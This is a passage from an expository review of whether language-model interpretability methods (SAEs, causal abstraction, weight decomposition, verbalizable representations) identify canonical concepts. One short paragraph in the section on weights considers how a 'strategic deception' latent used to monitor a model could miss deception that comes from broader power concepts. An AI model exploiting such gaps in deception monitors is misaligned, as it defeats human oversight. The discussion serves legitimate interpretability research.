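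The reply works against wasteful codes. Coding six colour and shape latents separately wastes 2.34 bits on every token, and a universal language could avoid that waste with a short statement that only one colour and one shape are present at a time. But the reply doesn't help us choose between the six latents and the nine composites. A program can transmit the six directions and an instruction to add each colour to each shape, which gives the receiver all nine composites for very few extra bits. The remaining difference between the dictionaries is itself a constant, and it may well be smaller than the difference between two universal languages. The same problem arises whenever a short program translates one list of concepts into another. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest program, so researchers have to use simpler codes, for which the choice does matter.

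### How much error to allow

Description length can rank dictionaries only after someone has decided how accurate they must be. In the dogs and labradors example, a dictionary with only a "dog" latent leaves about 17 percent of the hidden states' squared length unexplained. Adjusting that latent's direction and strengths can reduce this to 13 percent at best.

Fel and colleagues chose their tolerance by degrading DINOv3's vectors and measuring the effect on practical tasks. Image classification barely got worse with 20 percent of the variance missing, but estimating depth required an error of about 10 percent or less. The shortest description of the dogs has no latent for labradors at a tolerance of 20 percent, but needs a second latent at 10 percent. Neither description is wrong, but they give different lists of latents for the same hidden states.

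How error is measured matters as well as how much is allowed. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow error to be measured as either the squared reconstruction error or the damage to the language model's predictions when the rebuilt hidden states replace the originals. Leaving out a rare concept with a short direction always adds little squared error, but the concept has to stay under the second measure if the model relies on it to predict the next token.

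## Does influence on next-token prediction pick out one set of concepts?

Training shapes a language model's hidden states only for predicting the next token, so a natural proposal is to keep only the concepts that matter for this prediction. To apply it, we can infer what we can about the hidden states from the model's predictions alone, or we can change the hidden states and see how the predictions change. Changing the hidden states tells us more, because two models can make identical predictions from different hidden states.

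### What the predictions determine

A language model turns its last hidden state into predictions in a single step. Write f(x) for the last hidden state on context x, and g(y) for a vector that the model stores for token y. Then

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

The dot product gives each token a score, and the model rescales the exponentials of the scores so that they sum to 1. If we multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix M and every token vector by the inverse of Mᵀ, all the scores stay the same. The predictions therefore can't determine the hidden states completely.

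Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) work out in *All or None* how much freedom there is beyond this. Suppose two models have the same number of dimensions and make the same predictions in every context. If one model's hidden states span the whole space, and the differences between its token vectors do too (the diversity condition), then the two models' hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map.

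A second theorem covers models that fail the condition or have different numbers of dimensions. A component of the hidden state at right angles to every difference between token vectors has no effect on the predictions. The predictions therefore determine only the part of the hidden state that affects them, again up to an invertible linear map.

Some linear properties hold in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, suppose we append "Is the text written in English?" to a text, and a linear readout of the hidden state before the question gives the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". Every model with the same predictions then has such a readout, provided that the readout uses only the part of the hidden state that affects predictions. Parallel differences between token vectors may be only partly preserved. If the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest"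 is parallel to the one between "lucky" and "luckiest" in one model, the differences in other models with the same predictions are guaranteed to be parallel only within the part that affects predictions. Researchers nevertheless often see parallel differences in plots of the full vectors. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may favour some of the models with the same predictions over others.

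None of this helps to choose between the six colour and shape directions and the nine composites. A linear map M turns blue + square into M·blue + M·square, so both lists still reconstruct every hidden state after the change. But the map does change lengths and angles. For example, "blue" and "blue square" have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and a suitable M would give them any similarity strictly between −1 and 1 without changing any predictions. The squared error, the L1 penalty and the matching threshold of 0.7 all depend on lengths or angles, so an SAE's results partly reflect properties of the hidden states that the predictions don't determine.

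The theorems also apply only to the last hidden state. Hidden states in the middle of a model are even less constrained, since later layers could in principle undo any invertible change to them, linear or not.

### What assumptions about the text add

We might do better by assuming that the text itself comes from a set of concepts, as Jiang and colleagues did with their on/off variables. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, allow each concept to have any finite number of values and to depend on the others in any way. One combination of values generates both the context and the next token. Their main theorem is that

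f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c₁ | x), …, log p(c_ℓ | x)] + b

where c₁ to c_ℓ are all the possible combinations of concept values, and neither the matrix A nor the vector b depends on the context. The hidden state records how probable each combination is given the context, but in a linearly mixed form.

The theorem needs several conditions:

- The model predicts the true distribution of the next token.
- There are enough tokens with linearly independent difference vectors to span the space. For GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, that means 769 tokens.
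- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- Learning that one of these tokens comes next, and not another, barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, whether or not we already know the context.

Liu and colleagues consider the last condition mild, because a token usually depends on only a few concepts. But it can't hold for "blue" and "red" if colour is one of the concepts, and it has to hold for all the tokens used to span the space.

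Even if its conditions hold, the theorem recovers only the probabilities of the possible cases, up to a linear map. These probabilities are the same for every lossless recoding of the concepts, so the theorem doesn't identify one list of concepts. It doesn't distinguish {A, B} from {A, A xor B}, or colour and shape from a single variable with nine values. If there are more cases than dimensions, the linear map can't be inverted to recover the separate probabilities, and twenty on/off concepts already give more than a million cases.

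Liu and colleagues go on to derive concept directions. If two contexts differ in only one concept, they argue, the difference between the hidden states depends only on how the probabilities of that concept change. This step treats the log-probability of a combination as a sum over its parts:

log p(blue square | x) = log p(blue | x) + log p(square | x)

The equation holds when colour and shape are independent given the context. If A and B are independent in this sense, A and A xor B usually are not, so the derivation of directions favours {A, B}. But this preference comes from independence in the text, as in Garrabrant's argument about grue and bleen, not from the model predicting the next token.

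They tested the result on several families of language models with 27 sets of word pairs, each set differing in one on/off concept such as gender. Each concept's direction lined up with the weights of a linear classifier for that concept, and much less with the weights of classifiers for other concepts. This only weakly supports the result, because they trained the classifiers on the same pairs that supplied the directions. They also trained four types of SAE on the last layer of Pythia models and looked for the latent that best tracked each concept's classifier. The average correlation was below 0.8 for every type, so even the best-matching latents tracked these concepts imperfectly.

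### Changing a concept and watching the output

An intervention changes a hidden state and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Ablation removes a concept's contribution, and steering adds more of its direction. A swap replaces one concept with another, for instance by subtracting "blue" and adding "red". We can then keep a concept only if changing it changes the output as predicted. Causal similarity between latents uses the same idea.

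Suppose the coloured-shapes network has three components that use the hidden state h. One outputs the colour and another outputs the shape. The third is a single unit that computes max(0, blue · h + square · h − 1.5), where the six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. This unit is active only on blue squares. The table shows the effect of each intervention, starting from a blue square.

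| Intervention | Hidden state | Colour report | Shape report | "Blue square" unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | blue + square | blue | square | 0.5 |
| Swap blue for red | red + square | red | square | 0 |
| Remove blue | square | none | square | 0 |
| Remove square | blue | blue | none | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | none | none | 0 |

If the network had only the first two components, the six-latent list would be better. It gives us a single rule for swapping blue for red, whatever the shape: the colour report changes and the shape report doesn't. With the nine composites, we can also predict swaps correctly, because "red square" minus "blue square" is the same vector as "red" minus "blue", but we need a separate rule for each shape. The composites also include no latent for a colour without a shape, though someone could object that a list of concepts shouldn't have to describe that state,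 because it never occurs when the network processes real inputs. The interventions we allow therefore determine whether the six-latent list is better overall or only simpler.

The third component's behaviour supports using the composite "blue square" latent. Removing either "blue" or "square" lowers the component's activity by 0.5, but removing both also lowers it by 0.5, not 1, so we can't predict its response by adding up the effects of the six latents. With the composite latent, we can predict that the component is active when the latent is. If the component then adds its own direction to the hidden state, "blue square" becomes a separate concept variable in the next layer.

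Which concepts we keep also depends on the task. If we test the network only on questions about colour, removing the shape has no effect, so under the rule we would drop all three shapes. Whether a list passes therefore depends on the layer, the outputs and the interventions we choose.

### Training a dictionary on its effects

An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct hidden states, whether or not the details matter to the model. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead put the SAE's output in place of the hidden state, ran the rest of the language model, and trained the SAE to keep the predictions the same. Their loss is

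KL(ŷ, y) + λ · (sum of the latents' strengths)

Here y is the original distribution over next tokens, ŷ is the distribution with the SAE in place, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The language model's weights stay fixed.

An SAE trained this way might preserve the predictions while changing how later layers compute them. For instance, it could replace the vector for "blue" with some other vector that happens to make later layers predict the word "blue". Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version that must also reproduce the hidden states in all later layers. They compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, each starting training with 46,080 latents.

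| Training objective | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the hidden state | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Preserve the predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Preserve the predictions and later hidden states | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output cuts the number of active latents by more than half while degrading GPT-2's predictions by about the same amount. Many of the ordinary SAE's latents must therefore describe details with little influence on the next token. Braun and colleagues give an example of a direction with little effect on the output, which the ordinary SAE represents faithfully and the third SAE leaves out. Both output-trained SAEs also seem to split less. On average, the similarity between a latent's direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was 0.17 lower for the second SAE than for the ordinary one,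 and 0.04 lower for the third. A larger number of latents in the ordinary SAE doesn't explain this gap.

The second type of SAE, trained only on predictions, was the least reproducible of the three. Its latents were quite different from one random seed to another, while each of the other two types learned similar latents across seeds. If influence on predictions picked out a unique list, the second type should have been the most reproducible. Braun and colleagues conclude that many sets of latents can produce the same output by different paths through the network. Matching the later hidden states restores the stability, but then the latents depend on the model's internal states and not on its predictions alone.

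The new objective also leaves the incentive to merge concepts in place. It keeps the L1 penalty, which favours a single "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents, and the single latent preserves the predictions just as well.

Researchers still train on output error, partly to provide a standard of comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their decomposition of a language model's weights with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its input. They report that their method holds up better than the transcoders that were trained end to end when the evaluation procedure differs from the one used in training.

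### A test that any algorithm can pass

So far the interventions have used directions we already had. In practice, researchers often start with a hypothesis about what a model computes and search for directions that fit it. The framework for this is causal abstraction, in which a network implements an algorithm if the two respond the same way to matching interventions. A common search method is distributed alignment search.

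1. Choose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as one that first works out an object's colour.
2. Run the network on two inputs, say a blue square and a red circle.
3. Apply an invertible function, the alignment map, to both hidden states. Some of the resulting coordinates stand for the variable.
4. Replace those coordinates for the blue square with the ones for the red circle, undo the map, and run the remaining layers.
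5. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give for a red square.

Researchers train the alignment map to make step 5 succeed as often as possible, and measure its success rate on new pairs.

Everything depends on which maps we allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that meets five conditions:

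- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always give different hidden states, in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

This is roughly because each hidden state corresponds to only one input, so a complicated enough map can in effect look up the input and compute whatever value the algorithm assigns to its variable. After the swap, the map can choose a hidden state that leads to the required output. The map then performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network. With such a map, we could appear to show that a network computes colour and shape, or nine composites, or colour and something as contrived as grueness.

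Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. With a flexible neural network as the alignment map, the tests succeeded almost perfectly on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters whose weights were still random. After training, the success rate was lower for the two smallest models, which never learn the task. The largest model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect results throughout its training.

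However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. In a further experiment with different names in the training and test sentences, the learned map failed on the new names. Testing on unfamiliar inputs is therefore one way to detect a map that has memorised its answers.

### Restricting the maps

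A defender of causal tests can reply that nobody should allow arbitrary maps. With linear maps, the results for the 410-million-parameter model roughly followed its accuracy on the task, and came close to perfect only once it had finished training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a paper from 2025, notes that no pretrained large language model was then known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Restricting the test to linear maps may therefore exclude little. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction when there is reason to believe that the features are linear. But they point out that the test then can't show whether features are linear, and they offer no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

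Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a network that makes verbs agree in number with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output.

A linear map can exploit this neuron. Suppose the neuron has the value −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and a separate direction for number has the value −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The diagonal direction lies halfway between the two. We take a sentence about a man, with values (−3, −1), and replace its component along the diagonal with the one from a sentence about a woman, with values (3, −1). This moves the state by (3, 3), to (0, 2). The number value is now positive, so the network predicts "are". Gender appears to control the verb, even though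 nothing in the network connects them.

They call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They also found such features in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the constructed example, we could expose the problem by deleting the extra neuron, because the network's predictions would stay the same but the swap would stop working. In real models, we don't know in advance that any neuron is inert.

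Even an algorithm that correctly describes a network may not determine a unique set of directions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same network and algorithm can be aligned in several ways. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. To determine that, we must also require each variable to have its own separate block of coordinates.

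Interventions are still the best evidence that a model uses a concept. If swapping "blue" for "red" doesn't change the model's later predictions about colour, we have good reason to remove both from the list of concept variables. If the swap does change them, that is much weaker evidence for keeping both, especially when researchers searched for directions that would have this effect.

### Should the weights alone reveal the concepts?

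An SAE or an alignment map comes from running a model on a collection of text, so it may depend on that text. Heimersheim (2024) says in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* that a model's features should be a property of its weights, and that someone should be able to recognise them without access to the full dataset.

For example, suppose we train a language model on text that excludes Wikipedia, then train an SAE on the model's hidden states for text that includes it. The SAE will probably learn latents for Wikipedia's citation format or its neutral style. These latents help to compress the hidden states, but nothing in the model's training favored giving those patterns their own directions. Heimersheim worries about latents that exist only because a pattern is common in the SAE's training text, but doesn't object to an SAE missing a concept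 because that text lacks it.

Such a mistake could matter in practice. Suppose an SAE trained on transcripts of the strategy games Civilization and Risk has a latent that seems to represent strategic deception. The model may have no such concept, and its deceptive moves may come from a broader concept of power dynamics. Anyone who used the latent to monitor the model would miss deception that arises from power dynamics in other settings.

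Heimersheim proposes testing whether someone can tell five real SAE latents from five invented ones with similar properties, by running the model on individual prompts but without consulting the dataset. Success would be evidence that the latents belong to the model. There is some reason to expect success, since small networks that compute with overlapping directions seem to treat feature directions differently from arbitrary ones, for instance by suppressing noise in them.

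The coloured shapes would pass this test. The weights of the colour report contain the directions for red, green and blue, and those of the extra unit contain the sum of "blue" and "square". These weights stay the same if we run the network on text in which 80 percent of squares are blue, even though that change made the nine composites the shortest description. Finding the directions is much harder in a real model, because each weight matrix handles many concepts at once.

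### Taking the weights apart

Several recent methods try to solve this by splitting each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece measures how much of the direction v_c an incoming vector contains and adds that amount of u_c to the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes this as reading one direction and writing another. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, is unsuitable here because it gives no more pieces than the matrix has dimensions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* also rejects the method because it can't find mechanisms in superposition.

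*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements for the pieces:

- They add up to the original weights.
- Removing any combination of the pieces that are inactive on an input leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.
- As few pieces as possible are active on each input.

The methods differ mainly in how they decide which pieces an input needs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* estimated each piece's importance from gradients and kept a fixed number of the most important. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead learns to estimate importance, and checks the estimates by removing random amounts of the pieces estimated to be unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues choose the removals adversarially, to damage the output as much as possible.

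*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that methods based on hidden states don't yet give a canonical way to factor a model, partly because their features can split. The second requirement is meant to prevent this, and the coloured shapes show how. Suppose a matrix has a single piece that reads "blue". We could try to split it into three, one for each blue shape. The piece for blue circles would read

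⅓ blue + ⅔ circle − ⅓ square − ⅓ triangle

and the other two would follow the same pattern. The three add up to "blue", as the first requirement demands. On a blue circle, the first piece reads 1 and the others read 0, so only one is active. The split seems to work as well as the original.

On a red circle, however, the pieces are ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓. They sum to zero, so removing all three together doesn't change the output, but removing only one does. All three therefore count as active on every shape that isn't blue. The single piece for "blue" is active only on blue shapes, so it meets the requirements better. An SAE has no such safeguard, because its latents don't have to add up to anything fixed and training doesn't involve removing them in arbitrary combinations.

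The same requirements favour a composite where the network uses one. For the unit that is active only on blue squares, a single piece that reads "blue" plus "square" is better than two separate pieces, because a blue square then needs only one piece. The result would be separate colours in one matrix and a composite in another, which matches the intervention results.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model and found less splitting than in transcoders. They also edited the model's weights by hand and changed how it predicts emotions, which is some evidence that the pieces correspond to real parts of the computation. They call pieces that meet all the requirements strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

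The pieces may not be unique. A matrix that rotates a circle, like the attention head that lines up character counts with line widths, can be split into two pieces that read perpendicular directions in the plane, but any other perpendicular pair in that plane works as well. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, nearly all of them need both pieces whichever pair we choose, so the requirements don't favor any pair. Grouping the two pieces into a single component would remove the ambiguity, but Bushnaq and colleagues' grouping method depends on a constant that the researcher sets.

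These methods also don't fully meet Heimersheim's demand, because they use text to decide which pieces are active. The weights limit which lists of pieces are possible, but the choice among them still depends partly on the inputs. If every blue shape in the text were a square and every square were blue, we couldn't tell from those inputs whether a piece should read "blue", "square" or half of each. "Targeted Recovery" uses this dependence on data to decompose only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less computation than decomposing the whole model.

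## Must a canonical concept have a human name?

The shortest description and the causal tests can both select directions that nobody understands. A third way to choose between lists of concepts is to keep only the concepts that people can name. A direction that nobody can describe doesn't help explain a model, even if it makes the description shorter.

### How researchers score a name

A large dictionary has too many latents for people to label by hand, so researchers usually leave the job to language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of the procedure on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B:

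1. Collect up to 15 passages on which the latent is most strongly active.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini write a short description of what they have in common, such as "math expressions".
3. Assemble 100 test passages, 50 that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't.
4. Give the description and the test passages to a second copy of GPT-4o-mini, which predicts which passages activate the latent.

The score is the share of correct predictions. Guessing would give 0.5, and the latents of one fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Unlike the matching test for meta-latents, this procedure checks a description against actual text.

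A name for a latent can be wrong by having low precision or low sensitivity. Precision is the share of inputs activating the latent that fit the name. Sensitivity is the share of inputs fitting the name that activate the latent. The table shows how a perfect judge would score three names if all nine coloured shapes were equally common.

| Latent is active on | Name | Precision | Sensitivity | Score |
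|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything blue | "blue" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Everything blue | "blue square" | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Blue squares only | "blue" | 100% | 33% | 88% |

In ordinary text, the last mistake would lower the score even less. Blue things are rare there, so 50 random passages would give the judge few chances to be wrong. The score therefore mostly measures precision, and a latent that has lost part of its concept to absorption can still have a name that scores almost perfectly.

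Tests that use only random passages have a worse problem, as Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. Suppose a latent is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither. A judge given the description "Socrates" can then get a perfect score by always predicting that the latent is inactive.

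### Latents that miss examples of their own concept

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity without using names. They collected 15 passages that activate a latent, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. For a latent that is active on mentions of watermelons, the new passages would be other sentences about watermelons.

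Tian and colleagues applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of the 1,347 latents they tested whose names scored at least 0.9, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. They conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, although 82 is only 6 percent of the group. Badly written passages don't seem to explain the failures. Human raters judged 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of other real examples.

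Sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. In a separate comparison of smaller SAEs, it fell with width for all seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs.

These figures may be too favourable. Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79 percent of latents in the widest SAEs. The new passages were also modelled on examples the latent already responds to. If a "blue" latent is inactive on blue squares, its examples will show blue circles and blue triangles, so the new passages may never include a blue square. In early trials, adding automated descriptions to the prompt produced passages that activated the latents less often, apparently because the descriptions were too general. Sensitivity to a latent's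 written name is therefore probably lower than these averages.

### Rival lists have names too

Even with perfect measurements, we couldn't use names to choose between the lists. "Blue", "square" and "blue square" all describe possible latents with full precision and sensitivity, so the six colour and shape latents and the nine composites all pass the test. We can even describe grueness, since a symbol is grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1.

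Requiring short names would be using description length again, with English as the code. It would count against "a green 0 or a blue 1", but the result would depend on which words English has. Allowing only single words wouldn't settle the level of detail either, because "dog" and "labrador" are both single words. People can also coin a word for any composite they meet often enough, as in the "sidewalktree" example.

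### Can a random dictionary pass?

If good names show that an SAE has found the model's concepts, an SAE with random parts should do much worse. Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines, each of which trains only some of its parts:

- **Random directions:** the latents' directions stay at random values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Nearly random directions:** each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
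- **Random encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so the SAE can learn only the latents' thresholds and directions.

The table gives results for one SAE design with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The detection score measures how well the best single latent identifies a property such as sentiment or profession, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether editing latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without affecting others, such as its language.

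| SAE | Variance explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Names for the SAE with nearly random directions scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so passing the usual tests doesn't show that an SAE has found meaningful concepts. But their summary figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does that well on all of them. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

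The most successful baseline is also only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that starting point. By a rough calculation, the closest of 73,728 purely random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.1 to a given concept. The constraint therefore leaves room to learn a good deal about the model's directions. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, the similarity to a concept could still reach 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.68.

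A name describes when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, so the random encoder is the most relevant baseline for names. Only about 30 percent of the random encoder's latents had names that scored above 0.7. Good names are therefore harder to get by chance than the headline comparison suggests, but even random activation patterns produced some.

A dictionary of well-named latents can also be far from complete. In artificial data with 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, three of four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions. They recovered the common ones and missed almost all the rest. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43 percent.

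Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues as evidence that SAEs find features even in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, whose weights are random. An untrained model's hidden states still depend on which token it is processing, so a latent could be active on the word "blue" and be accurately named after it, although the model has learned nothing about colour. A good name can therefore reflect a pattern in the text that the model has never learned to use.

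### A list of units for explanations

Zhang and Wang approach names from the user's side. They ask what a dictionary must be like if people are to explain a model's behaviour with it, and answer that its latents should be atomic interpretable units. A unit is atomic if an explanation assigns influence to it directly and doesn't break it down any further. They require the following of the whole dictionary:

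- Each latent represents one concept.
- No two latents represent the same concept.
- Every concept has a latent.
- No latent goes unused.
- Only a few latents are active on any one input.

These requirements can identify a dictionary only after someone has listed the concepts. If the list contains three colours and three shapes, the six latents meet the requirements and the nine composites don't. If it contains the nine coloured shapes, the result is reversed. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that one must fix the concepts at a stated level of detail before testing whether each latent has a single meaning. Their atoms are atomic for a particular explanation, but not necessarily for the model.

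They also checked more than 600 SAEs for failures in the dominant latents, which supply the largest share of the total activity on an input. They suspected that averages over all latents hide these failures. To score a description, they had a language model rank three passages by how strongly each should activate the latent. A random ranking would be right one time in six.

For the most dominant quarter of latents, the ranking was right 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the others. Zhang and Wang interpret this as a sign that the dominant latents have more mixed meanings. The gap is small, and two of the seven SAE designs showed no significant gap. But they found a similar pattern in SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, where they didn't need a language model as judge.

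The evidence of redundancy is clearer. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. But some of these partners may represent different concepts, because "blue" and "blue square" would also count as redundant at this threshold.

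One pair of latents from Pythia 160M shows why a good name can mislead. One is active on definite articles and the other on possessives such as "whose", and they are rarely active together. Judged by their names, they would seem to be separate concepts, but their directions have a similarity of 0.74. Zhang and Wang added each direction to hidden states where neither latent was active. One raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word by 0.56, and the other raised it by 0.61. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, and suggest that an SAE might likewise divide "colour" into several latents that are active in different contexts. A name based on a latent's examples describes the contexts where it is active, and may miss the effect it shares with other latents.

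### Concepts people have no word for

Selecting concepts by name would also exclude any concept that a model uses but people lack. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that humans and machines have different concepts. They propose new words for both kinds of concept, so that people can refer to a machine's concepts and teach it their own. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many contexts but specific enough to carry precise information.

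Researchers have created two new words for language models, one that controls the length of a model's responses and one that makes them more varied. These examples show that a new word can give people some control over a model's behaviour. But English already has words for length and variety, so neither example reveals a concept that people lacked. To reveal one, researchers would have to find a variable the model uses, teach people a word for it, and check that those people can then recognise new cases and predict what the model will do.

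It is also hard to tell whether a latent has no name or has one that nobody has found yet. Bricken and colleagues' third base64 latent, for example, had no obvious rule at first, and deleting all unnamed latents at that point would have discarded a good concept.

### Words a model is ready to say

So far, people or other language models have supplied the names. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) instead looks for representations that a model itself can put into words. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these representations to the brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning.

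The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the model's vocabulary a direction in each layer. For a layer ℓ, they measured how small changes in the hidden state at one token affect the last layer's hidden states at that token and later ones. They then averaged over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ. If g(y) is the vector the model stores for token y, as before, the token's direction is

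v(y) = J_ℓᵀ g(y)

Moving a hidden state in this direction makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to output y now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. A representation is verbalizable in this sense if it is a sum of a small number of these directions, each with a positive strength. The researchers usually allowed up to 25.

Experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other Anthropic models tested whether such representations matter. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

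The researchers defined these directions by their effect on which words a model says, so that effect is expected. The stronger evidence comes from concept directions they obtained from average hidden states, without the lens. They split each one into a verbalizable part and a remainder, and used each part separately to swap one concept for another.

| Test | Variance in the verbalizable part | Success with that part | Success with the remainder |
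|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has thought of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Questions with an unstated middle step | about 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

In the second test, success with the remainder fell to 6 percent when the researchers also prevented the remainder from changing the verbalizable part in later layers. Most of the effect therefore depended on the verbalizable part, which is a small part of the concept's representation. The model uses this same part for many purposes. For example, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, but only 76 of 192 such swaps made the expected answer the model's first choice.

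Other computations bypass these representations. When the model read a Spanish passage, the direction for "Spanish" was active. When the model was asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, replacing this direction with the one for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But with the same replacement, the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

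The difference is even sharper for character counts. When the model only had to continue text with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared among the leading tokens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model used the count in both cases, but it held the count in a form it could put into words only in the second. The number of characters in a line is easy for people to name, so the fact that a concept has a human name doesn't show that a model represents it verbally, even when the model uses it.

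### Does the model's vocabulary give a canonical list?

These results favour some representations over others based on how the model uses them. The lens also wasn't fitted to the tasks it was tested on, which makes it harder to explain the results as parasite features. But the candidates still come from us, because the tokens are pieces of human text. A concept such as "prompt injection" shows up as two separate tokens because it has no single token. If "blue" and "square" are tokens and "blue square" isn't, the lens provides the six colour and shape directions but not the nine composites. Adding "bluesquare" to the tokenizer would add a direction for that composite.

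The active tokens also don't each represent a separate concept. When the model read a list of 80 animals, directions for nearly all of them became active within the first few words, including those for many animals it had not yet read. The researchers think the animal words jointly represent the category "animal". Counting each active token as a concept variable would give dozens of variables where the model may have one.

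The same hidden state also equals many different sums of token directions, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. Limiting the number of active tokens helps, but the researchers call their choice of limit somewhat arbitrary. Verbalizable representations also account for at most about 10 percent of the variance in hidden states. A complete list of concept variables would have to cover the rest, which includes much of the model's grammar and bookkeeping.

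### Evidence, convenience or definition?

If the definition of a concept required that people could name it, the list of concepts would depend on the audience. A programmer might recognise a latent for base64 that encodes readable text, while another reader would see random letters. The model would be the same for both, so this kind of nameability can't be what makes a concept canonical for the model. Requiring it is still reasonable if we want units for explanations, as Zhang and Wang do, because nobody could use an explanation made of units they don't understand.

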